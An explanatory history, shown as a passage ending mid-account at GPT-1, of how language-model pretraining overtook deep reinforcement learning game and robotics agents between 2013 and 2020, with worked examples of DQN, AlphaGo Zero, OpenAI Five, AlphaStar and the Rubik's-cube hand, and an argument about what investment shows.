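# How language-model pretraining overtook deep reinforcement learning agents, 2013–2020, and what it shows about investment

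## What were the two approaches, and what argument is drawn from their contest?

Between 2013 and 2020, AI researchers pursued two main ways of getting general ability out of large neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The best-known RL systems of those years played Atari games, Go and StarCraft, and a few of them controlled robots. Pretraining teaches a network to predict parts of a large body of data, usually the next piece of a text, without rewards or actions.

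Deep reinforcement learning agents that played games were the famous projects for most of the period. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) traces how the largest AI models went from classifying images to playing games around the middle of the 2010s, and then to generating text. One could draw a lesson about investment from the shift to text, because the approach with more money behind it lost to language-model pretraining. The strength of that lesson depends partly on what each method produces.

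### Learning from reward

In Breakout, an Atari game, the player slides a bat to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. An RL program playing the game receives the current screen as a grid of numbers, called the observation. A rule called the policy turns the observation into a probability for each available move, say 0.5 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.2 for staying put. The program picks a move at random using these probabilities, and the game advances by an instant. The reward is the increase in score, which is zero unless the ball has knocked out a brick. The program then receives the new screen and repeats the process.

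In deep RL a neural network serves as the policy, or judges how good each action is. Training adjusts the weights so that moves which tend to precede high rewards become more likely. What counts is the total over many steps, which OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a tutorial from the company that later released ChatGPT, calls the return. In its simplest form the return is just a sum:

R = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

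A common variant multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a brick that falls a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one that falls immediately. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, so training can reinforce a move that earns nothing by itself, such as sliding the bat towards the spot where the ball will come down.

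The game is an RL environment, a simulated task with a way of scoring it. If the game needs an opponent, developers can train the agent against copies or past versions of itself, which is called self-play. Some of the famous agents also learned from scratch, starting from random weights without human examples or pretraining.

### Learning from text

A language model takes a fragment of text, such as "The first person to walk on the Moon was" (an example from Shanahan's 2022 paper *Talking About Large Language Models*), and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters. If the training text continues with "Neil", the score for the prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to "Neil". A probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.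 Training shifts the network's weights a little to lower the score, then does the same for "Armstrong" and each token after it, through billions of tokens. The average score per token is the model's loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this loss, averaged over stretches of 1,024 tokens, as its main measure of performance.

The result, before any further training, is a base model. A program generates text by repeatedly running the network, picking a likely next token and adding it to the text. Shanahan points out that the same procedure that completes a sentence about the Moon landing also completes one about Frodo Baggins with "the Shire". The scoring does not distinguish an answer that is true of the real world from one that is true only in a novel.

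### Why one of them yields an agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. The Breakout program is an agent because its outputs change what it receives next, and training keeps or discards those outputs according to their consequences. When a network is trained to predict text, its predictions do not change the text that comes next, and its score would not improve if they did. If it gives "Neil" a tiny probability, the next word in the training text is still "Armstrong".

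*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree with three components: intelligence, the range of actions open to the system, and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one state of its environment to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, though it acquires one if its designers arbitrarily give one class double weight. A network that models the distribution of human text is not goal-directed by this definition either.

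That is easy to change, however. In the simplest case Shanahan describes, a developer puts a hidden preamble before the user's question, introducing a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI, so that the most likely continuation is a helpful answer. The base model is unchanged, and the conversational system consists of the model plus the program around it. A more ambitious program can state a goal in the input text at every step, carry out whatever action the model writes, and feed the result back in. Developers can also change the model's weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained network on a narrower task. Fine-tuning often includes RL from human ratings of the model's answers.

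One reason text predictors convert so readily into agents is that people wrote their training text for purposes. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network which predicts such text well comes to represent the writer's likely beliefs and goals, so language models can serve as building blocks for systems that act. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could play the part of an agent after training on prediction alone, and regards this sort of imitation as a form of RL in its own right. If that is correct, the two approaches are less distinct than their training methods suggest.

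The distinction between agents and predictors remains, though. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base models with versions of the same models tuned with RL from human feedback. The tuned versions were consistently worse at predicting text, even text similar to their tuning data, and retraining them on prediction did not bring them back to the level of the base models. A predictor can therefore become an agent, but it then predicts less well. Because the same network can be either, "agent" and "predictor" are best taken as names for what a system has been trained and set up to do.

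### Counting the computing power

Comparing the two approaches requires a common measure of effort, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* explains that progress also depends on algorithms and data, but these are hard to track, while compute is easy to quantify.

The small unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The large unit is the petaflop/s-day: a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, kept up for a day. Since a day has 86,400 seconds,

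1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Despite the "per second" in its name, the unit measures an amount of computation rather than a speed. OpenAI compares it to the kilowatt-hour in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Lohn and Musser estimate that an ordinary laptop would take about a year to do that much computation.

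For example, OpenAI estimated the compute used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. It multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them, and got about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. As a check, it multiplied the speed of the two graphics chips by the five or six days they ran, assumed that they did useful work a third of the time, and got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

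For language models, there is a shortcut for estimating training compute. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the network makes a prediction, and the step that adjusts the weights takes about twice as many operations. Kaplan and colleagues therefore estimate six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with a billion parameters that trains on ten billion tokens needs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.7 petaflop/s-days.

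These compute figures are approximate. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains on its methods page, *Estimation*, that compute often has to be estimated because developers do not report it directly. The figures also cover a single training run, so they exclude salaries and failed experiments. Agents generate their own data by playing, but OpenAI's figure for an early Atari agent counts the updates to the network and omits the compute used to run the game.

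### The contest in dates

The years for the agents below come from the survey of earlier work in *VideoGameBench* (2025), a test of how well newer models play video games. The years for the language models come from Shanahan.

| Year | Agents | Text prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | First deep RL agents for Atari games | |
| 2015 | Agents master Atari games from screen pixels | |
| 2016 | Superhuman play at Go | |
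| 2017 | | The Transformer, the network design behind later language models |
| 2018 | | BERT |
| 2019 | StarCraft II and Dota 2 | GPT-2 |
| 2020 | | GPT-3 |

### The argument

An investment advantage is a lead in money, computing power or skilled people that one approach holds over a rival. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents held the investment advantage.
2. Pretraining overtook them all the same.
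3. So an investment advantage does not decide which approach leads.
4. So today's lead of agent training may not show that agency is intrinsically more useful.

The first two steps are claims of historical fact, and both need qualification. Money, computing power and people need not have gone together; a field can have the biggest training runs without having the most researchers. "Overtook" also assumes that the two approaches were competing for the same goal. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, describes pretraining more as a stage that agent research had skipped than as a rival to it. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he calls the years of RL on games a misstep and says that he and others pursued agents too early, before they had language models to build them on.

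Step 3 has a weak and a strong reading, depending on what "decide" means. The weak reading is that investment does not always decide the outcome, so an approach can have the larger share of resources and still lose. The strong reading is that investment matters little to the outcome. If the first two steps are true, a single case is enough to prove the weak reading, but it falls far short of proving the strong one. Lohn and Musser note that by 2020 the text generators were themselves the largest models in the field, so the episode gives no example of an approach that took the lead and held it on a small budget. The strong reading would also contradict economic theory on lock-in, the state in which an approach keeps its lead because of past investment even if a rival would do better with equal support.

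The choice of reading matters for step 4 because "lead" can mean two things. One is a lead in investment. Laboratories now spend heavily on further RL for pretrained models, much of it on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments for these laboratories. The weak reading is enough to answer this kind of lead, because if heavy investment in agents in 2016 was a poor guide to which approach would do best, heavy investment in agents today is weak evidence too.

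But "lead" may also mean a lead in results, with the agents doing more useful work than anything else on offer. Explaining that lead away requires attributing it to money, which the strong reading rules out. If investment matters little, a lead in results is mostly a sign of merit, and the conclusion is reversed, since today's agents are then ahead because agency is more useful. The argument therefore works better in its modest version, which allows that money may have helped today's agents even though it didn't decide the earlier contest.

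This affects the prospects for non-agentic AI systems, which are built to predict or explain and not to pursue goals through actions. Bengio and colleagues propose one for safety reasons. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2012 that people should by default picture advanced AI as a "tool" of roughly this kind, and for a time the language models seemed to support his view. In the 2023 forum thread *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant judged that both camps had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become far more general than the tool camp expected and yet remained "extremely non-agentic". The same commenter had expected that so much general ability would require agency. Others thought that development was heading towards agents regardless.

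Gwern makes two arguments against tools, and neither depends on which approach is ahead. First, an agent can always decline to act and just answer questions, so the best agent should at least equal the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. Second, a human who has to approve each step slows the process. If the human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The history of 2013 to 2020 refutes neither argument, since Gwern also holds that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. One can accept that the early agents lost for that reason and still expect agents to win once they start from pretrained models. Step 4 is worded with "may" because, even if every earlier step holds, the argument only removes one piece of evidence that agents are superior and provides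 no evidence that they are not.

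## What did the game-playing and robotics agents achieve?

Between 2013 and 2019, agents trained by RL kept winning at games that general learning programs had played badly, which made it harder to hold Gwern's view that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Most of the field's reputation came from five systems. DeepMind, in London, built agents for Atari games, Go and StarCraft II. OpenAI built one for the team game Dota 2 and another that used a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube.

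### Atari games

DeepMind's Atari agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), took in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and produced a number, Q(s, a), for each joystick move the game allowed. Q(s, a) is a learned estimate of the return the agent will collect if it makes move a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent needed no separate policy network because it made the move with the highest Q, apart from a share of random moves that let it discover alternatives.

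Nobody can supply the right value of Q in advance, so the training program builds a target out of the network's own later estimates:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the move, s′ is the situation the move led to, and the maximum is taken over the moves a′ available there. As before, γ discounts later rewards. If the move ends the game, the target y is r. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))².

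Take an invented moment in Breakout. The bat slides left and no brick falls, so r = 0. The network had rated that move at 2.50. On the next screen it rates left at 3.00, staying put at 2.60 and right at 2.20. With γ = 0.99,

y = 0 + 0.99 × 3.00 = 2.97

The old estimate was 0.47 too low, and the update raises it part of the way, perhaps to 2.55. Over millions of updates, the value of a falling brick passes back one step at a time to the moves that led to it.

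Earlier researchers had found that this kind of learning could become unstable when a neural network made the estimates. One reason is that the agent's own moves determine its training data. If it favours going left, nearly all its examples come from the left of the screen, and each one closely resembles the one before. DeepMind addressed this with experience replay, in which the program stores the last million frames and trains on small batches drawn from them at random. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without it.

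Another problem is that the target changes during training. Raising Q for one screen tends to raise it for the next screen too, which raises the target, so the estimates can keep rising. The 2015 version of DQN therefore computes y with a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, and updates the copy only at intervals.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) tested DQN on seven games and compared its average score with those of random play and an expert human who had practised each game for about two hours. The last column below gives DQN's scores on the scale DeepMind adopted later, where random play is 0% and the human is 100%.

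| Game | Random | DQN | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human on three games. Mnih and colleagues describe its play on Beam Rider as close to human, which is a generous description of 53% of human performance. They attribute its poor results on three other games to the need for long-term strategy.

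In February 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported results on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They used a larger network than two years earlier and trained it on five times as much play, about 38 days per game. DQN beat the best earlier RL methods on 43 games and scored above 75% on the human scale on 29. The title's "human-level" refers to that 75% threshold, which DQN missed on the other 20 games. In Breakout it found what the team regards as the best strategy, digging a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks.

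The agent did worst at Montezuma's Revenge, which Mnih and colleagues give as their example of a game that demands longer planning and remained a major challenge for every existing agent. They also note that the agent could not tell large gains from small ones, because training counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 to keep the numbers manageable across games. Although the algorithm and its settings stayed the same, DeepMind trained a new network for each of the 49 games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a few Atari games remained difficult, and no paper reported success on a set of 57 until 2020.

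### Go

DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. The versions that won these matches first learned from human experts' moves, then improved through RL. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes how DeepMind's successor program, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself, starting from random weights and the rules of the game.

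A single network looks at the board and gives two outputs: a probability p for every move, and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. Before each move the program runs a tree search, which plays out possible continuations. In training it ran 1,600 simulations per move, taking about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation walks down the tree of continuations, at every position following the move with the highest value of

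Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P, shifts towards less-tried moves as N grows, and settles on moves whose Q stays high. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates Q for each move along the path.

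Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B only 0.2, but the positions after B keep looking better. After 1,600 simulations the search might have visited B 1,000 times, A 400 times and everything else 200 times. The simplest rule for choosing a move is to pick in proportion to visits, so the program plays B with probability 0.625. It goes on in this way, playing both sides, until the game ends and the rules determine a winner, z = 1 or −1. Then training adjusts the network to reduce

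(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π stands for the search's probabilities, here 0.625 for B and 0.25 for A. (The full formula adds a small penalty for large weights.) The first term improves the prediction of the winner. The second is the same kind of negative-logarithm score that language models train on, with the search's choices in place of the next word. After the update the network suggests B sooner, the next search starts from better suggestions, and the games it produces are stronger training material.

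After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it played that version under the conditions of the 2016 match and won 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master was a similar program that, unlike AlphaGo Zero, used human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals in January 2017.

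Silver and colleagues also measured how much of this strength came from the network alone. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The complete program rated 5,185. The network alone, playing its highest-rated move without searching ahead, rated 3,055, slightly below the version that had beaten Fan Hui. Searching ahead during play therefore added more than 2,000 points.

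Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaGo Zero needed no knowledge beyond the rules of Go. Those rules let a computer work out the exact result of any move and determine the winner with certainty, millions of times over, which affects how widely the method can be applied. AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in a different order from people. Human beginners learn "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, among their first lessons, but the program learned them only late in training.

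### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete on a large map to destroy the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) presents the game as a step from board games towards the messiness of the real world. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, acted about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute match, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. It chose each action from thousands of possible ones and saw only the parts of the map near its own side's units.

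OpenAI Five used five copies of one network with 159 million weights, and each copy controlled one hero. It learned by self-play, facing its latest version in 80% of games and an older version in the rest. Unlike DQN, it learned a policy directly, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

PPO pairs the policy with a second output that predicts the return still to come. If things turn out better than predicted after an action, the action has a positive advantage, A, and training makes it more likely. If they turn out worse, A is negative and the action becomes less likely. The danger is overreaction: the games in a batch come from the old policy and are a poor guide to a very different one. PPO therefore looks at the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

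min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits, and OpenAI set ε to 0.2. If a successful action had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not improve the training objective for that batch. Further increases require data from new games. The team considered several other algorithms early on, and PPO was the first to make any progress.

When a win or loss comes only after 20,000 steps, it is hard to work out which steps mattered. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which also gave points for intermediate successes. A win was worth 5 points to each hero, destroying an enemy barracks was worth 6, and each unit of gold was worth 0.006. A hero lost 1 point by dying. Because heroes grow much more powerful as a match goes on, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. Five hundred gold was worth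 3 points at the start and 1.08 after 20 minutes. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss.

Most of these weights came from team members' familiarity with the game, so a good deal of human judgement went into an agent that learned by self-play. That judgement was helpful but not essential, at least at a modest level of skill. In a small experiment, the team rewarded only wins and losses, and the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed far more games.

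The main training run of OpenAI Five, an agent that played Dota 2, lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. The game's publisher kept releasing new versions and the engineers kept changing the agent, so they transferred the trained weights to an altered network more than twenty times, a procedure they called surgery. In August 2018 the agent lost both its games against professionals at The International, the game's world championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in a best-of-three match, winning the second game in under 21 minutes.

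OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days, because a single match can overstate the strength of an agent whose opponents have had no time to study it. The system played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. Berner and colleagues counted as wins 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Without those, the system won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. OpenAI also trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game and code. After two months, it was beating the original in over 98% of games, so the result did not depend on one lucky training run.

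However, OG lost at a reduced version of Dota 2. The agent supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules controlled equipment purchases, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and the courier that delivers items. The agent also received positions, health and other facts as numbers, all at once, whereas a human has to read the screen and click for details. Berner and colleagues don't think this biased the comparison much. They expected the agent to improve if it took over the scripted decisions, but saw no reason to do the work once it was superhuman.

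### StarCraft II

DeepMind had been working on StarCraft II over the same period. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues list OpenAI's shortcuts: simplified rules, a limited set of heroes, scripted subsystems and handcrafted rewards. On 30 October 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

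AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a game in which two players each build a base, gather resources and raise an army. Each player chooses one of three races with different units: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. An agent has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step and sees only what its own units see. AlphaStar does not search ahead as AlphaGo did, because that requires an accurate model of what will happen next, which is hard to get in StarCraft II. Its networks first learned to imitate human games and then improved through RL, mainly using a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

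Simple self-play works poorly in such a game because strategies can form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest self may repeat this cycle endlessly, forgetting how to beat A by the time it has learned to beat C. DeepMind therefore used a league, a growing collection of frozen past agents that the current ones had to keep beating.

The main agents, one for each race, are the ones DeepMind wanted to end up with. They spend about a third of their games on self-play and most of the others on past members of the league, favoring opponents that give them trouble. In one version of the rule, an agent meets each opponent with a probability proportional to its chance of losing to that opponent. If a main agent beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, its chances of losing are 10%, 50% and 80%, so it meets them in about 7%, 36% and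 57% of these games.

Other agents, called exploiters, train only to find weaknesses. A main exploiter targets the current main agents. When it beats all three in more than 70% of games, or reaches its time limit, the league keeps a frozen copy and resets the exploiter to its starting weights to find a new weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that defeat the whole league. An exploiter can be useful with a single trick, even if it isn't a good all-round player, because the main agents then have to learn the defence.

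Vinyals and colleagues tested these ideas in a smaller setup with one race and one map. Self-play alone produced an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from a mixture of self-play and play against past opponents. But agents trained by self-play alone won only 46% of games against their hardest-to-beat past version, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

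The full league ran for 44 days with 12 agents in training and produced almost 900 players. DeepMind then entered the main agents on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder, under anonymous accounts. They reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest tier, and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

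People usually object to results in StarCraft II because a computer can issue commands faster than any human hand. AlphaStar could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds and, like a human player, had to move a camera around the map to see details. A professional player, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, approved these conditions as fair, but he was also a member of the team and co-wrote the paper. In December 2018, an earlier version with looser limits had won all ten games of two series, one against Wünsch and one against another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. A prototype with a camera then lost a game to Komincz.

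The ladder result is weaker than a win over a world champion. By DeepMind's percentage, up to 180 players on one regional server ranked as high or higher. Each final rating also rests on few games, 30 per race on top of the 60 that an intermediate version had played. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that, because opponents did not know whom they were facing, the trial did not measure how AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for its weaknesses. OpenAI's public event let people try this, so it was the harder test in this respect.

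### A robot hand

In October 2019 OpenAI presented a five-fingered robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the sequence of turns. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) says explicitly that the work addressed sensing and control rather than finding the solution. The network learned to follow instructions to rotate the top face by a quarter turn or flip the cube so that another face was on top, without dropping it.

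That was still hard. A robot cannot practise for thousands of years without wearing out, so the team trained the policy in a simulator, again with PPO. The policy earned a reward for getting closer to the goal, gained 5 points for reaching it and lost 20 for dropping the cube. But no simulator exactly reproduces the friction, springiness and looseness of a real cube in real fingers, so a policy that fits the simulator too closely fails on the robot.

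The usual remedy is to vary the simulation at random, so that reality becomes one more variation. Engineers previously had to choose the ranges by hand. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) lets the training process choose them:

1. Every property of the simulation, such as the size of the cube or the strength of gravity, starts at a single value.
2. From time to time the program fixes one property at the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy copes.
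3. If the policy does well enough there, the range widens by a small step, and if it does badly, the range narrows.

Training got harder as the policy improved. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with the true value of 9.8, and the simulated cubes were 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres wide.

For the final test, the team had the hand apply a standard competition scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as undoing one. The full scramble required 43 successful steps, made up of 26 rotations and 17 flips. The team gave each policy ten attempts and also recorded how often the hand completed the first half.

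| How the policy trained | How the system read the cube's faces | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, several months, widest ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

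The 20% figure represents two successes in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. The trend down the table is more informative than any one entry, and it shows that the hand completed more steps when the ranges in training were wider. Akkaya and colleagues point out that almost all cubes take fewer than 26 quarter turns to solve, so the full scramble is close to the worst case. But the best figures depended on a special cube that reported the angles of its own faces. When the team used cameras to measure the angles instead, the hand never finished, even though they had cut a corner out of each centre sticker to make the faces easier to read.

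The policy adjusted itself during an attempt even though its weights were fixed, because the network had a memory of recent events. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the time for a flip fell by about 1.6 seconds from the first attempt, to roughly 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory midway, the hand slowed down and then recovered, which suggests that the network had been inferring the properties of the particular cube and hand. The real robot could still make several turns and flips while wearing a rubber glove, with fingers tied together, or while someone prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, though the team did not count successes in those trials.

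### What contemporaries took the results to show

The builders of these systems connected them to general intelligence from the start. In February 2015 Mnih and colleagues wrote that they had set out to create a single algorithm that could develop a wide range of competencies, which they called a central goal of general artificial intelligence that had eluded earlier efforts. Learning 49 games with one set of settings was good evidence of a general learning method, even though each game needed its own network. It was much weaker evidence that anyone was close to a single agent with many abilities, since nothing a network learned in Breakout was used to learn Pong.

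AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, shifted attention to whether agents needed human knowledge. In a commentary published alongside it in October 2017, the computer scientist Satinder Singh took the result to suggest that systems based on RL "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise", as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported. The evidence was strong for Go. DeepMind had trained a second network of the same design on human games, and the self-taught player surpassed it within a day, although the human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves better. The result was weaker evidence about AI in general, and DeepMind's StarCraft agent, which started from human games, soon gave a reason for caution.

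By 2019 both laboratories were describing their games as practice for the real world. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics, like StarCraft, require real-time decisions based on incomplete information. Berner and colleagues expected long time horizons and hidden information to become increasingly central to more capable AI, but they were more careful about the reach of their own method. They conjectured that it could solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies at once. This did not cover tasks such as answering a question or drafting a letter, which have no opposing team and for which nobody had a simulator in 2019.

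## How did text prediction overtake the agents?

By the middle of 2020, a language model could answer questions and draft short news articles, tasks that the Dota 2 method could not handle. In 2015, researchers were using text prediction as initial training for networks that would then sort documents into categories, and they needed several years to find out how much else it could do.

### The loss on a short sentence

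Most of the models in this line of research learned by lowering their average loss per token. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the formula is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the network gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling." and some invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
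| kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| is | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| boiling | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 13.41, so the loss is 13.41 / 5 = 2.68. About half of it comes from "kettle", which no amount of training would let a network guess from "The". But a network that has learned what kettles do might give "boiling" a probability of 0.6, which would lower the loss to 2.54. Grammar, facts and the tone of a passage all help with guesses like this, so training on the loss rewards a network for learning them.

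Researchers often report e^L, called the perplexity. Here it is about 15, so on average the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

### Prediction as a warm-up, 2015–2017

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, used recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. One task was to classify IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The network was hard to train from random weights, and making it larger could cause training to fail. The best version trained this way misclassified 13.50% of the test reviews.

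Dai and Le then pretrained the network on unlabelled text and started the main training from the resulting weights. Pretraining it to predict the next word reduced the error to 7.64% (8.98% elsewhere in the paper). Pretraining it to read a whole review and then reproduce it reduced the error to 7.24%, just below the previous record of 7.42%.

Next-word prediction, which later took over the field, came second here. Dai and Le suspected that it taught the network to look only a few words ahead. It did not help on the much shorter reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where the error was 21.7%, against 20.3% for a network without pretraining. The results were more promising with more data. When Dai and Le trained the network to reproduce 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon, the Rotten Tomatoes error dropped to 16.7%. Unlabelled text seemed able to substitute for labelled text, which is far more expensive.

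Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained such a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). The training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable, but one of the network's 4,096 internal units came to track this. A simple cut-off on that unit's value classified 92.30% of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. The network wrote praise when the researchers fixed the unit at its positive value, and mostly complaints when they fixed it at its negative value.

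This was good evidence that predicting characters can teach a network something as abstract as approval. The same experiments also showed a limit, which the team called a capacity ceiling. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point while the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that used common short phrases. The team thought this was partly because product reviews rarely discuss hospitality or location. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, a history of this line of papers, describes this mismatch between product and business reviews as a key insight that led the researchers to train on more and more varied text.

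### GPT-1 and BERT, 2018

Next, in June 2018, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* introduced the model now known as GPT-1, which used a Transformer instead of a recurrent network. A Transformer can draw directly on any earlier token in its window, which was 512 tokens long in GPT-1, whereas a recurrent network has to rely on its running summary of the earlier text. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained the model on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it separately for each task.

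The tasks came in different formats, so the team rewrote them all as strings of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, the program joined the passage and question to each candidate answer and ran the network on each combination separately. A small added layer turned the outputs into a probability for each answer. Apart from that layer and a few separator tokens, the network stayed the same for every task.

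GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 datasets, often beating systems that specialists had designed for a single task. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, where the previous best was 77.6%. On RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, it scored 59.0%, up from 53.3%. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the overall score rose from 68.9 to 72.8. The model did worse than an earlier system on one of the smallest datasets, with about 2,500 examples, scoring 56.0% against 61.7%. Pretraining seems to have mattered more than the new Transformer architecture. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2* puts the gain from pretraining at 15% and from the Transformer at 5%.

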